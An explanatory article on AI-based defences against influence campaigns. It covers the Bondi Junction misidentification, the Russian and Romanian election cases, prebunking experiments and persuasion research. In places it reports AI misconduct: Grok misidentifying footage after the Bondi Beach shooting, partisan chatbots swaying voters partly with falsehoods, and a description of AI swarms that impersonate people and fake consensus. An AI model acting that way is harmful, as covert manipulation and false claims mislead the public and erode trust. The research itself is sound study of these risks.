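# Defensive AI Persuasion Against Manipulation Campaigns: Whether It Works and When It Is Justified

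## What is defensive AI persuasion?

Defensive AI persuasion means using an AI system to change or protect people's beliefs in order to counter an influence campaign. An influence campaign is a coordinated effort, often by a state and often with its source hidden, to change what a population believes or does. For example, a chatbot might warn voters before an election or argue against a conspiracy theory in conversation, or an AI system might write a series of posts that answer propaganda. Deleting false posts and banning accounts serve the same purpose, but they are moderation rather than persuasion because they change what people can see, not what they think of it.

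The idea gained ground once large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could write convincing arguments in seconds. In *Can AI persuade us?*, Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan describe AI persuasion as dual-use, because the systems that mass-produce misleading content can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories. They see the main danger in scale, speed and coordination, more than in the force of any single message. In *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare*, Van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025), who work at Dutch and Australian defence research institutes, argue that people alone cannot match the volume and speed of manipulation campaigns, and that some use of AI in the defence is therefore hard to avoid.

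### The Bondi Junction case

Van Diggelen and colleagues built their proposal around an attack in Sydney. On 13 April 2024, just after 3.30 pm, a man in a psychotic state stabbed 16 people in a shopping centre at Bondi Junction, according to the NSW Coroners Court (2026). Six of them died. A police officer shot the attacker dead, and police named him as Joel Cauchi, aged 40, at about 8.40 the next morning. In the 17 hours before he was named, social media users blamed other people for the attack.

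In *Benjamin Cohen was falsely accused of the Bondi Junction stabbings*, written for the Australian broadcaster ABC, Nguyen and Workman (2024) traced how the false accusation spread. The earliest false posts blamed a Muslim. At 6.59 pm an account with 37 followers named a Jewish university student, and within 35 minutes two more accounts, each with fewer than 100 followers, repeated the name. At 11 pm Simeon Boikov, a pro-Kremlin influencer who was living in the Russian consulate in Sydney to avoid arrest, posted the name on X as an unconfirmed report. His post drew more than 400,000 views. Mentions of the student rose from 125 to over 72,000, though many came from users trying to refute the claim.

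The BBC's *Sydney mall attack* attributes the post's reach partly to Boikov's paid blue tick, which moves a user's posts up in other people's feeds, and reports that the student received antisemitic threats. The television network Channel 7 gave the rumour authority when it named the student on its breakfast programme shortly after 6 am. According to the news site Crikey (2024), the network first mentioned him online the previous evening, between 8.30 and 9.30.

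Suppose that the police or X had had an AI defender. It could have started weeks before that afternoon with prebunking. This means warning people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they meet it, by showing them a weakened example and refuting it. Researchers also call this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine. The warning could have described the familiar pattern in which obscure accounts name a culprit after an attack and larger accounts then "report" what people are saying.

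Between 4.30 and 7 pm the defender could have said only that police had not identified the attacker. After 6.59 it had a specific rumour to answer but could not disprove it. Very few people had seen the claim by then, and a public rebuttal would have spread the student's name to many who had never heard it.

Crikey records that the best chance to respond came at 8.39 pm, when the state's police commissioner said that the attacker was probably a 40-year-old man and that police no longer suspected terrorism. The student was 20, so a defender could have pointed out the age difference in reply to each post that named him. It could have done this more than two hours before Boikov's post spread widely, and without knowing who the killer was. It could not yet have said with certainty that the rumour was false, but it could have given readers a good reason to doubt it.

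From 11 pm onwards the task was debunking, which means correcting a false claim after people have seen it. The defender could have replied to posts from the large accounts or answered users who asked whether the story was true. Once police had named Cauchi, it could have stated the facts without hedging. It would still have had false claims to correct after that. Full Fact's *Sydney student misidentified as Bondi attacker in viral online claims* shows that the student's name was still circulating more than a week after the attack.

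All this assumes that the defender gets its facts right. After a mass shooting at a Jewish festival on Bondi Beach in December 2025, users turned to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to check what they were seeing. The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reports that Grok described genuine footage of a bystander taking a gun from an attacker as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, and misidentified the bystander in another image as an Israeli hostage.

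Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* traced a false name for the bystander to an apparently AI-generated news site registered on the day of the attack. Grok's answers improved after users corrected it. Lange and Lechterman's *Combating disinformation with AI* (2021) had warned more generally that corrections can backfire while the facts are still emerging. AI systems have the least reliable material to draw on when a correction would help most.

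### Influence campaigns, persuasion and manipulation

Nobody has proved that the Bondi Junction rumour was an influence campaign. Marc Owen Jones, a disinformation researcher who analysed the posts for the ABC, saw signs of one in the account that first named the student: few followers, a short posting history and no authentic link to any place. Nobody knows who ran the account or why it named that student. Disinformation about the Bondi Beach shooting is a clearer case. *Fake quotes fuel Bondi Beach attack disinformation* (Elmas, 2025) describes a group of Facebook pages, run from Vietnam, that posted AI-generated articles and invented quotations about the attack several times a day.

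How much this uncertainty matters depends on the defender's goal. Lange and Lechterman compare definitions of disinformation based on the intention to harm with definitions based on harm itself. In their view, a defender who only corrects the public record can use a harm-based definition and need not trace anyone's motives. A defender who wants to punish or deter the people spreading a claim has to tell the culpable from the innocent, which generally requires evidence of intent.

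Persuasion is changing someone's belief or attitude through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, uses a similarly wide definition that also counts messages that only reinforce an existing response. Reinforcement matters here because much defensive work aims to keep a true belief in place.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. The law lecturer Tegan Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, who shares only a surname with the student, examined the concept in a critique of the European Union's draft AI Act. Van Diggelen and colleagues condense Cohen's account into four marks. A manipulator

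- subverts the target's conscious decision-making;
- hides the content of the message or the intent behind it;
- exploits a cognitive, emotional or other weakness in how the target decides;
- obstructs the target's capacity to pursue other aims, chosen for themselves.

Van Diggelen and colleagues judge that Boikov's message met these criteria because he was not open about his intent and stirred strong emotion that made it harder for readers to decide for themselves. This is plausible, but it depends on an inference about his motive. Boikov told the BBC that his was the first large account to warn that the claim was unconfirmed. Many users who replied to him still took the student to be the killer.

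In Cohen's analysis, hidden intent is the most important of the four marks for distinguishing manipulation from open persuasion. An app that helps someone stop smoking may play on the user's weaknesses through peer pressure and emotional appeals, but the user knows what the app is for and wants to quit. A gruesome warning label on a cigarette packet uses fear openly. By contrast, a tobacco company that pays influencers to show its products in their posts hides that it is trying to influence people.

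Cohen also considers a film spliced with images of cancerous lungs, shown too briefly for viewers to notice, to get them to give up smoking. The method is manipulative even though the aim is good. A defender can therefore manipulate people while telling the truth in a good cause, which is why van Diggelen and colleagues require their proposed system to be completely open about its identity and intent. Persuasion is disclosed if the audience is told who is speaking, that the speaker is an AI, and what it aims to achieve, and covert if any of these is hidden.

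### Five choices that distinguish defensive systems

Builders of a defensive system must decide whether it acts before people are exposed to a false claim, which is called prebunking, or afterwards, which is called debunking. In practice the two can overlap, because the same message may forewarn one reader and correct another who has already seen the claim. The best-known AI version of debunking is the debunking dialogue, a conversation in which an AI argues against a false belief the person has stated. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* reports that an experiment of this kind by Costello and colleagues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent.

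The builder also chooses whether the system only answers questions or also sends messages to people who have not asked. A system that waits for questions intrudes less, but it reaches only people who already doubt enough to ask. The builder must also decide what to disclose and who will operate the system. The operator may be a state, a platform, an AI company or a civil group such as a charity or university, and this choice determines who is responsible for mistakes.

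Finally, the system's target may be one claim ("this student was the killer"), a technique (blaming a scapegoat) or a political attitude (trust in elections). A factual claim can be checked against evidence, but an attitude is harder to call mistaken because people may distrust an institution for good reasons.

Four cases show how differently these choices can combine. Before the European elections of June 2024, the organisation Moonshot, Google and Google's unit Jigsaw ran short videos on how to spot manipulation. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* describes the campaign. The videos covered scapegoating, taking things out of context and discrediting opponents, and they reached more than 120 million YouTube users, according to *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*.

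In the United States, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, had an AI write refutations of rumours about voter fraud and voter rolls, and delivered them as an article or through a chatbot. Grok is the third case. In the fourth, described by Lange and Lechterman, the city of Minneapolis tried to secretly employ influential people to spread its talking points during the trial over the murder of George Floyd, and faced a backlash when the plan came to light.

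| Example | When | Initiative | Openness | Operator | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU election videos, 2024 | Before exposure | Pushed | Disclosed; organisers public | Platform company with civil groups | Techniques |
| Linegar and colleagues' articles and chatbot | Before exposure | Assigned by the researchers | Part of a survey study | Universities | Specific rumours, and trust in elections |
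| Grok after the Bondi Beach shooting | After exposure | On request | Disclosed as a chatbot | AI company | Single claims |
| Minneapolis influencer plan | During a trial | Pushed | Covert | City government | The city's talking points |

The videos and the Minneapolis plan belong in the comparison even though neither depended on an AI system, because AI could now write a new prebunk for each rumour or play the part of the influencer. Writing prebunks this way is already feasible. WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation* describes a template that people review once and an AI can then adapt quickly to each new false story.

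### How researchers measure an effect

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with the same basic design. Participants rate how strongly they believe a claim, often from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Researchers randomly assign them to a treatment group, which receives the defence, or a control group, which does not. Everyone then rates the claim again. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the treatment.

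*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) uses this design to test a warning about AI. After participants first rated a belief, some saw the warning and others did not. All of them then had a conversation of at least three exchanges with a language model that tried to change their minds, and rated the belief again.

An invented example shows the calculation. Before the treatment both groups rate the claim about the student at 60 on average. Afterwards the treated group stands at 45 and the control group at 57, perhaps because some people had second thoughts unprompted. The treatment effect is the change in the treated group minus the change in the control group:

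(45 − 60) − (57 − 60) = −15 − (−3) = −12 points.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a 12-point effect has a standardised size of 12 ÷ 25, or about 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Because the effect is an average, 12 points could mean that everyone became slightly less sure, or that one person in five dropped from 60 to zero while the rest did not move.

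The control group matters most when a defence works by preventing harm. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), an experiment with AI-written prebunks, confidence rose by 1.01 points among untreated participants and by only 0.05 among treated ones, so the prebunk prevented a rise of 0.96 points. A researcher who looked only at the treated group would have seen almost no change and might have concluded that the prebunk did not work.

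The result also depends on what the control group does. Linegar and colleagues gave their control group a placebo, AI-generated material on other voting topics, so that merely reading or chatting with an AI could not explain the difference. Both groups then read real articles containing the rumours. To test whether the effects lasted, the study followed up with participants. In the days before the 2024 presidential election, 5,432 registered voters took part, and 4,385 answered again the week after it. One treatment can have some effects that last and others that fade. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, the reduction in rumour belief persisted, while the gain in trust in national elections faded within a week.

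### What it means for a defence to work

Lower belief in one false claim is the narrowest kind of success. A broader aim is discernment, the ability to tell true content from false, or fair content from manipulative. Measuring it requires showing people both good and bad content. Suppose a viewer flags six of ten misleading posts and three of ten fair ones, and after a training video flags eight misleading posts and five fair ones. The viewer now detects more misleading posts, but the gap between misleading and fair posts flagged is still three. The video has only increased the viewer's general scepticism, a tendency to disbelieve more of everything.

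Real interventions can fail in this way. *Tune in to the prebunking network* (2025) tested three videos, each about one fallacy, on 1,603 people. All three made viewers better at detecting the fallacy they covered, but only the video on the straw man (attacking a distorted version of an opponent's view) improved discernment. The video on moving the goalposts appeared to make viewers more distrustful of relevant content in general.

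Newer experiments are designed to distinguish sharper judgement from blanket disbelief. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions, including no briefing, a prompt to think about accuracy and an explanation of misinformation strategies. Participants then rated both true and false claims, so the researchers could check whether any drop in belief was limited to the false ones.

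Changed behaviour is a separate outcome, and surveys capture it poorly. People may share a story they half doubt, or believe one and do nothing. The student in Sydney was harmed by what people did. Thousands of strangers sent him connection requests on LinkedIn, and some people threatened him. A defence that lowered average belief by 12 points might have done little for him if the most active accounts kept posting. Persuading a few large accounts to wait for the police might have spared him most of the harm, even if average belief stayed the same.

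## How much do manipulation campaigns change what people believe?

A defence is worthwhile only if the campaign it counters would otherwise do harm. Most published figures on influence campaigns are little help in judging harm, because they measure either effort (what the organisers produced and spent) or reach (how many people could have seen the material). Neither shows whether anyone changed their mind, or went on to vote or act differently.

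At the height of Russia's operation around the 2016 US election, 400 people at the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. An estimated 126 million Facebook users could have seen the content over two years, including people who scrolled past it or never opened the app on the day a post appeared.

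### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) examined the same operation's reach and its relationship to people's beliefs and behaviour. The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly between April 2016 and just before the election, then asked them afterwards how they had voted. They also collected all 1.2 billion posts made in the eight months before the election by the accounts these people followed, and used Twitter's own list to identify the Russian ones. This let them test whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had moved further towards Donald Trump than people with fewer.

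About 63 per cent of users had at least one Russian post in their feed, which implies some 32 million Americans, but 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed held about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, and the typical (median) user's feed held none. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already supported the candidate it favoured.

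Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and either people's positions on eight election issues or how far apart they thought the candidates were. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is small. Their best estimate for votes was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. The upper end is about the same as Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, so the study makes a decisive effect unlikely but does not by itself rule one out. However, only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so any effect on the whole electorate would be smaller.

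The design has other limits. Nobody assigned the posts at random, so people with high exposure may have differed from others in ways the survey missed. The researchers knew which posts were in a feed but not which ones the user read. They studied only Twitter and did not examine the hacking and leaking of documents, which was another part of Russia's interference.

The same study raises the possibility that the campaign had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, and so reducing their trust in the electoral system. If so, defenders who exaggerate an enemy's power to manipulate voters help the enemy by reducing that trust further.

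Researchers could not lawfully or ethically send Russian propaganda to randomly chosen voters before an election, so the nearest substitute is experiments on open political advertising. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects several large field experiments of this kind. In one, Aggarwal and colleagues showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. In another, published in 2025, Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and detected no change in turnout, polarisation or views of the candidates. These results make it hard to believe that a few posts a day swing a national election. They are less informative about hidden campaigns, because an ad names its sponsor and voters can discount it.

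### Romania's annulled election

The 2024 Romanian presidential election is the case most often cited as evidence that manipulation campaigns can have a large effect. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had been almost unknown, came first in the first round on 24 November. The Constitutional Court annulled the result two days before the run-off planned for 8 December. The Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis* reports that the court cited the opaque use of digital technology and AI in the campaign, and violations attributed to "state actors", whom other Romanian authorities identified as Russia.

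The evidence of the effort behind the campaign is fairly specific. *Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next* reports that intelligence files declassified by the president describe 25,000 pro-Georgescu TikTok accounts that became highly active two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them were created in 2016 and had been mostly dormant since. Their posts appear to have been coordinated through a channel on the messaging app Telegram. VSquare, an investigative news site, puts payments linked to the campaign at $381,000.

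*The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a study of researchers' access to platform data, groups the alleged methods into three:

- coordinated accounts produced fake engagement, which pushed Georgescu into TikTok's search recommendations;
- at least one undisclosed campaign paid small influencers to describe an ideal candidate without naming him;
- supporters used the gifts that viewers can send during livestreams to amplify political content.

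The campaign's effect on the vote is much less clear. VSquare reports that Georgescu's support rose from 5 to 23 per cent in three weeks and attributes the rise to the campaign. But this is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Many Romanians already distrusted the established parties, and some of them might have found an outsider candidate anyway. Perhaps the TikTok operation changed few political attitudes and mainly introduced Georgescu to people who already wanted someone like him, which could still be enough to decide an election.

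Spending is a poor guide to reach on TikTok, where a cheap video can reach a huge audience if the recommendation system picks it up. The sceptics' argument about money is therefore also weak. ZNetwork's *Romanians Told to Vote Better* calls the operation insignificant, comparing the €380,000 allegedly paid to influencers with the €11 million that a rival, Marcel Ciolacu, spent on campaigning.

Settling the question would take data like that of Eady and colleagues, linking what individual voters had in their feeds to how they voted. Outsiders do not have such data. According to *The Great Data Standoff*, journalists had to scrape TikTok themselves or rely on third-party tools, and the intelligence agencies did not clearly explain how they had investigated the platform.

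Two years later, even the official account is unsettled. In November 2026, President Nicușor Dan said that the annulment had not legally rested on Russian interference. Within hours he added that Moscow had still tried to manipulate the election, according to Elbers (2026) in *2024*, a newsletter on Romanian affairs. On 3 December he went further, saying that Georgescu had ties to Russia and had benefited from a Russian disinformation campaign, according to *Російський слід у виборах Румунії* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал. He promised a report with the details.

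The report had still not appeared by 6 December, according to the headline of Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026). Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) says that, without clear evidence, each side has settled on its own explanation. Whether or not the campaign changed the vote, Romania's response to it has become a source of mistrust. Courts and regulators facing a similar case would have to act on evidence of what a campaign tried to do, because evidence of its effect may come years later or never.

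### What AI adds: more output and persuasive conversations

AI reduces the effort a campaign needs. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence campaign. Its operators copied articles from other outlets almost word for word until 20 September 2023, when they began rewriting them with OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers could date the change because fragments of the operators' instructions to the model appeared in published articles. One fragment was a note that the text favoured Republicans and Trump.

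After the site switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier earlier period and covered a wider range of topics. Wack and colleagues then had 880 Americans read articles on the war in Ukraine from before and after the change. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' main claims by about the same amount, and readers found the site equally credible. The survey did not measure how many people read the site in real life. In the operation's best-known success, tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated an invented story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts.

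Conversations may persuade people more than articles do. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate in the US, Canadian and Polish elections. Participants rated the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after a short conversation. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that pro-Trump bots moved Kamala Harris's voters towards Trump, and pro-Harris bots moved Trump's voters towards Harris.

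404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the shifts in Canada and Poland reached 10 points in many cases, about three times those in the United States. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests that the chatbot had less to add in the United States because Americans already knew a great deal about both candidates. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the shift remained when the researchers contacted participants again weeks later. Chatbots that were not allowed to use facts and evidence had less than half the effect.

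These are large effects by the standards of political research. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on this experiment and a related one by Hackenburg and colleagues, the political scientist Lisa Argyle notes that the average effect of a US political campaign is often zero.

### Why a large effect in a conversation can be small in a population

Lin's participants had agreed to take part and to talk to a chatbot, and they knew that it would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out in its summary. A campaign has to find its audience first. A rough estimate of its effect on a whole population is

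share of people reached × average effect on each person reached × share of the effect that lasts.

Suppose that 2 per cent of voters have such a conversation, that it moves each of them by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that a third of the change remains on polling day. The average voter has then moved by 0.02 × 10 × 1/3, or about 0.07 points. If every voter had the conversation, the average would be about 3.3 points. The share of voters who have the conversation, which is an invented number here, affects the result far more than any plausible improvement in the chatbot's arguments.

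Other factors could reduce the effect further. People tend to seek out sources they agree with, so those who choose to talk to a partisan chatbot may already support its candidate, much as the Russian posts of 2016 mostly reached strong Republicans. The other side can run chatbots too. And someone whose rating of a candidate rises from 20 to 30 will usually still vote for the opponent. But a campaign that finds undecided voters in a close race needs to persuade very few of them.

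A source's reputation also affects how persuasive it is. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried over three rounds to talk participants out of mistaken beliefs about economics. It was less persuasive when people had been led to see it as politically biased. Outside the laboratory, opponents will make that accusation against a defender who openly uses an AI. An attacker can avoid this disadvantage by posing as an ordinary person.

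AI may not need a conversation to persuade people. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments with 4,829 people that reading an AI-written message shifted attitudes, even on polarised questions such as a ban on assault weapons. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor letting the reader discuss it was clearly more persuasive than a generic text. That counts against the fear of messages customised for every voter, but it also means that a campaign can use short posts, which are far easier to put in front of people than a dialogue.

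### AI swarms and the case for scepticism

The most serious warnings are about campaigns that try to persuade people in the places where they already talk. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone, adapt to responses as they come in, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts could be detected because they posted the same text at the same time, but a swarm could give each account its own voice and history.

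The expected harm comes more from apparent agreement than from any single argument. People judge what is normal or true partly by what others seem to think, and they give extra weight to views that many people appear to have reached independently. A thousand accounts run by one operator could fake that independence. Repetition may add to the effect, because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes how AI can reword one message for many accounts instead of copying it.

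Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional and do not report a measured effect of a swarm on an electorate. They add that some attackers may not mind being caught, since people who learn that fake accounts are everywhere come to distrust real ones too.

They also argue that defenders could not simply send out swarms of their own. Platforms tend to reward outrage and group loyalty over civil or careful messages, and an honest defender cannot use the impersonation, deception and emotional exploitation that make a malicious swarm effective.

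Simon and Altay think that people with such fears underestimate how hard mass persuasion is. They draw on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues that most attempts fail when the message conflicts with people's incentives, preferences or values. They think the main constraint is attention rather than content, since the internet already holds more falsehoods than anyone reads, and people who consume them mostly go looking for them. Repetition also has no effect when people distrust the source. They cite an analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at recognising false news and err mainly by doubting true news.

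The 2024 elections support the sceptics so far. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) agree that generative AI did not cause the catastrophe some had feared, but they warn against mistaking this for stability. Part of the sceptical case is also becoming dated. Simon and Altay rely on a 2024 survey in which only 7 per cent of people used generative AI for political news and 27 per cent trusted it for this. As more people choose to ask chatbots about politics, paid experiments will differ less from ordinary life. Distrust of a source also offers little protection if people mistake a swarm for their neighbours.

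Manipulation campaigns seem most likely to change beliefs where few other messages circulate. Even sceptics such as Simon and Altay accept that AI-generated content could have more influence there. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues found the largest shifts outside the United States, where voters may have heard less about the candidates. Georgescu also fits this pattern, since he was barely known a few weeks before the vote, though nobody has shown that the TikTok campaign won him the first round. A defender with limited resources therefore has more reason to watch obscure candidates, local contests and breaking news than a presidential race in which voters have already heard both sides.

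## Does warning people about manipulation protect them?

A defender who can guess what a campaign will say, or which tricks it will use, can warn people before it starts. Most experiments find that warned people believe false claims slightly less, or recognise a trick more often. It is less certain whether warnings improve people's judgment or only make them more suspicious of everything.

### How inoculation works

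The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the 1960s. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* explains the analogy with vaccination. Just as a vaccine contains a virus too weak to make someone ill but strong enough to trigger antibodies, a psychological inoculation contains an argument too weak to persuade someone but strong enough to make them think critically about it.

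Applied to the rumour after the Bondi Junction attack, it would work like this:

1. Forewarning. The defender tells people that someone may try to mislead them: after an attack, strangers online often name the wrong person.
2. Weakened example. People see a harmless version of the trick, such as an invented post that names a fictional culprit "according to several accounts".
3. Refutation. The defender explains what is wrong with the post: the accounts are copying one another, and none of them has a source.
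4. Later exposure. People meet the real rumour and already have an answer to it.

The forewarning is meant to motivate people to prepare a defence, since few do so for a belief they do not expect anyone to attack.

This example warns about a technique. Nobody could have written a warning about the claim itself in advance, because that would have required saying that a particular student was not the killer. Warnings about claims suit rumours that come back in much the same form, such as stories of voter fraud before an election. A defender can prepare a warning about a technique months ahead, but readers have to recognise the technique in an unfamiliar setting.

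*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), an early experiment on warning people about manipulation techniques, used news articles that gave false balance to the two sides of the climate debate. The articles lowered readers' estimates of how much climate scientists agree. Explaining the technique to readers beforehand reduced its influence.

The two kinds of warning have overlapping effects. According to *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires*, earlier research found that an inoculation works about equally well whether or not it refutes the exact arguments people meet later. People therefore seem to learn something more general than a memorised answer.

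*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* points out two weaknesses in McGuire's original version of inoculation. It assumed that people start with an accurate belief that needs protecting, but many have already absorbed a popular rumour. It also had them read rebuttals passively. The psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden responded with a "broad-spectrum" inoculation against manipulation techniques, which they built into online games such as *Bad News*, where players use the techniques themselves.

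### AI-written warnings before the 2024 US election

Linegar and colleagues gave voters an AI-written warning or a placebo before they read published articles containing election rumours. Some rumours were about lawsuits alleging that non-citizens had registered or voted in Arizona and Nevada, and others were about dead people and 150-year-olds on the voter rolls.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the warnings from instructions that the researchers had refined by reviewing its drafts. The article and chatbot versions used the same arguments. The chatbot followed a script, so its conversations were closer to a structured interview than a free debate. One AI agent interpreted the voter's message, a second kept track of which point to cover next, and a third wrote the reply.

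Before the warning, participants' agreement with the rumours averaged 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Democrats averaged about 2.5 and Republicans about 7, so many participants had probably heard such claims before, and for them the warning was partly a correction. The table gives the difference between the warned group and the placebo group.

| Outcome, 0 to 10 | Straight after | After the election |
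|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours that the warning covered | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in the rumours that it did not cover | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08, too small to tell from zero |

Part of the warning's immediate effect was to prevent the articles from strengthening belief in the rumours. After reading the articles, the placebo group moved 0.19 points towards the rumours, while the warned group moved 0.13 points away from them. The effect was almost the same for Democrats, independents and Republicans, which is encouraging because the warning contradicted what most of the Republicans believed. But the difference between the groups, about a third of a point, is small on this scale, and few people can have dropped a rumour altogether.

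The effect on rumours that the warning did not mention is harder to interpret. Linegar and colleagues see it as broader resistance to election misinformation, in line with earlier research on inoculation. It could also mean that the warning made people doubt any surprising claim about elections. The trial cannot fully separate these explanations because participants did not rate any true claims about election problems. The rise in confidence in the national count is some evidence against general distrust.

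That rise had faded by the second survey. Linegar and colleagues attribute this to the "winner effect", the tendency of people whose side has won to trust the election more. After Donald Trump's victory, Republicans' confidence rose by about one point relative to Democrats', several times the effect of the warning. Although the warning worked on the beliefs it addressed, it did little for trust in elections more generally, and it made no clear difference to people's confidence that officials would correctly count their own ballot or those in their county.

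The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would work better than the article. In a simple comparison, the article reduced belief in the rumours by 0.66 points and the chatbot by 0.29, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers assigned about 90 per cent of participants to the chatbot, which left only 624 people in the article group, too few for a precise comparison.

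Low use may explain some of the chatbot's weaker result. Of the people assigned to the chatbot, 31 per cent sent fewer than three messages. When the researchers excluded people who had barely looked at their material in either format, the overall effect rose from 0.32 to 0.46 points. People who finish a conversation may differ from those who do not, so 0.32 is the safer estimate of what a real campaign would achieve. On this evidence, a defender has no reason to build a chatbot for warnings when an article would do.

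### Short videos on YouTube and Instagram

Before AI could write warnings on demand, researchers tested short videos about manipulation techniques. In 2022 Roozenbeek and colleagues ran such videos as YouTube ads aimed at people who watched US political news. Viewers answered a quiz question about the technique within 24 hours of seeing a video, and about 5 to 10 per cent more of them got it right than in the randomly chosen control group, according to *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026). Google has since shown these and similar videos to hundreds of millions of people.

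Van der Linden and colleagues then tried the method on Instagram, where people quickly scroll past what doesn't interest them. They showed a 19-second video to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. It warned that posts may play on people's emotions and used an absurd headline linking yoga to "terrifying full body cancer" as its weakened example. One to ten days later, some users saw a quiz that asked them to identify the trick in another invented headline. Of those who had seen the video, 59.6 per cent answered correctly, compared with 38.2 per cent of the control group.

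This gap of 21 percentage points is much larger than the one on YouTube, but the study design was much weaker. Instagram's advertising system did not let the researchers assign users to groups truly at random. They also counted people as treated only if they had watched at least half the video, which probably selected for more interested viewers.

Only about 1 per cent of users answered the quiz. To collect 403 answers from each group, the researchers had to target about 45,000 treated users but 188,000 untreated ones, so treated users were about four times as likely to respond. The video may have made them more willing to answer, or they may have been more willing from the start, in which case some of the 21 points is not due to the video.

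The quiz had one question with two answers to choose from. Someone guessing would be right half the time, so the control group did worse than chance, which suggests the wrong answer was tempting. Recognising a trick in a quiz is also only a first step towards disbelieving a message that uses it or deciding not to share that message.

Warning people about a technique, such as emotional language, can also make them distrust accurate posts. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that a post can be emotionally charged without being misleading. An accurate flood warning, for example, is frightening. If a video leaves people suspicious of every frightening post, it may protect them from a false alarm but also make them ignore a real one.

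### Better judgement or more suspicion?

The Instagram quiz had only one headline, which was manipulative, so a user who had learned to call everything manipulative would have passed. Researchers can use signal detection theory to separate better discernment from general scepticism.

In signal detection theory, a reader feels some suspicion about every post, usually more about false posts than true ones, and flags a post as false when the suspicion passes a threshold. A warning could help by widening the difference between how suspicious false and true posts seem, which would increase the reader's sensitivity, the theory's term for discernment. Or it could only lower the threshold, so that the reader flags more true posts as well as more false ones. This is a change in response bias.

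The usual measure of sensitivity is

sensitivity = z(share of false items flagged) − z(share of true items flagged).

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0. Suppose a reader flags 60 per cent of false posts and 20 per cent of true ones. The reader's sensitivity is z(60%) − z(20%) = 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09. The next two rows show how a warning might change this reader's results.

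| Reader | False posts flagged | True posts flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 60% | 20% | 1.09 |
| After it, only more suspicious | 75% | 35% | 1.06 |
| After it, with better judgement | 75% | 20% | 1.52 |

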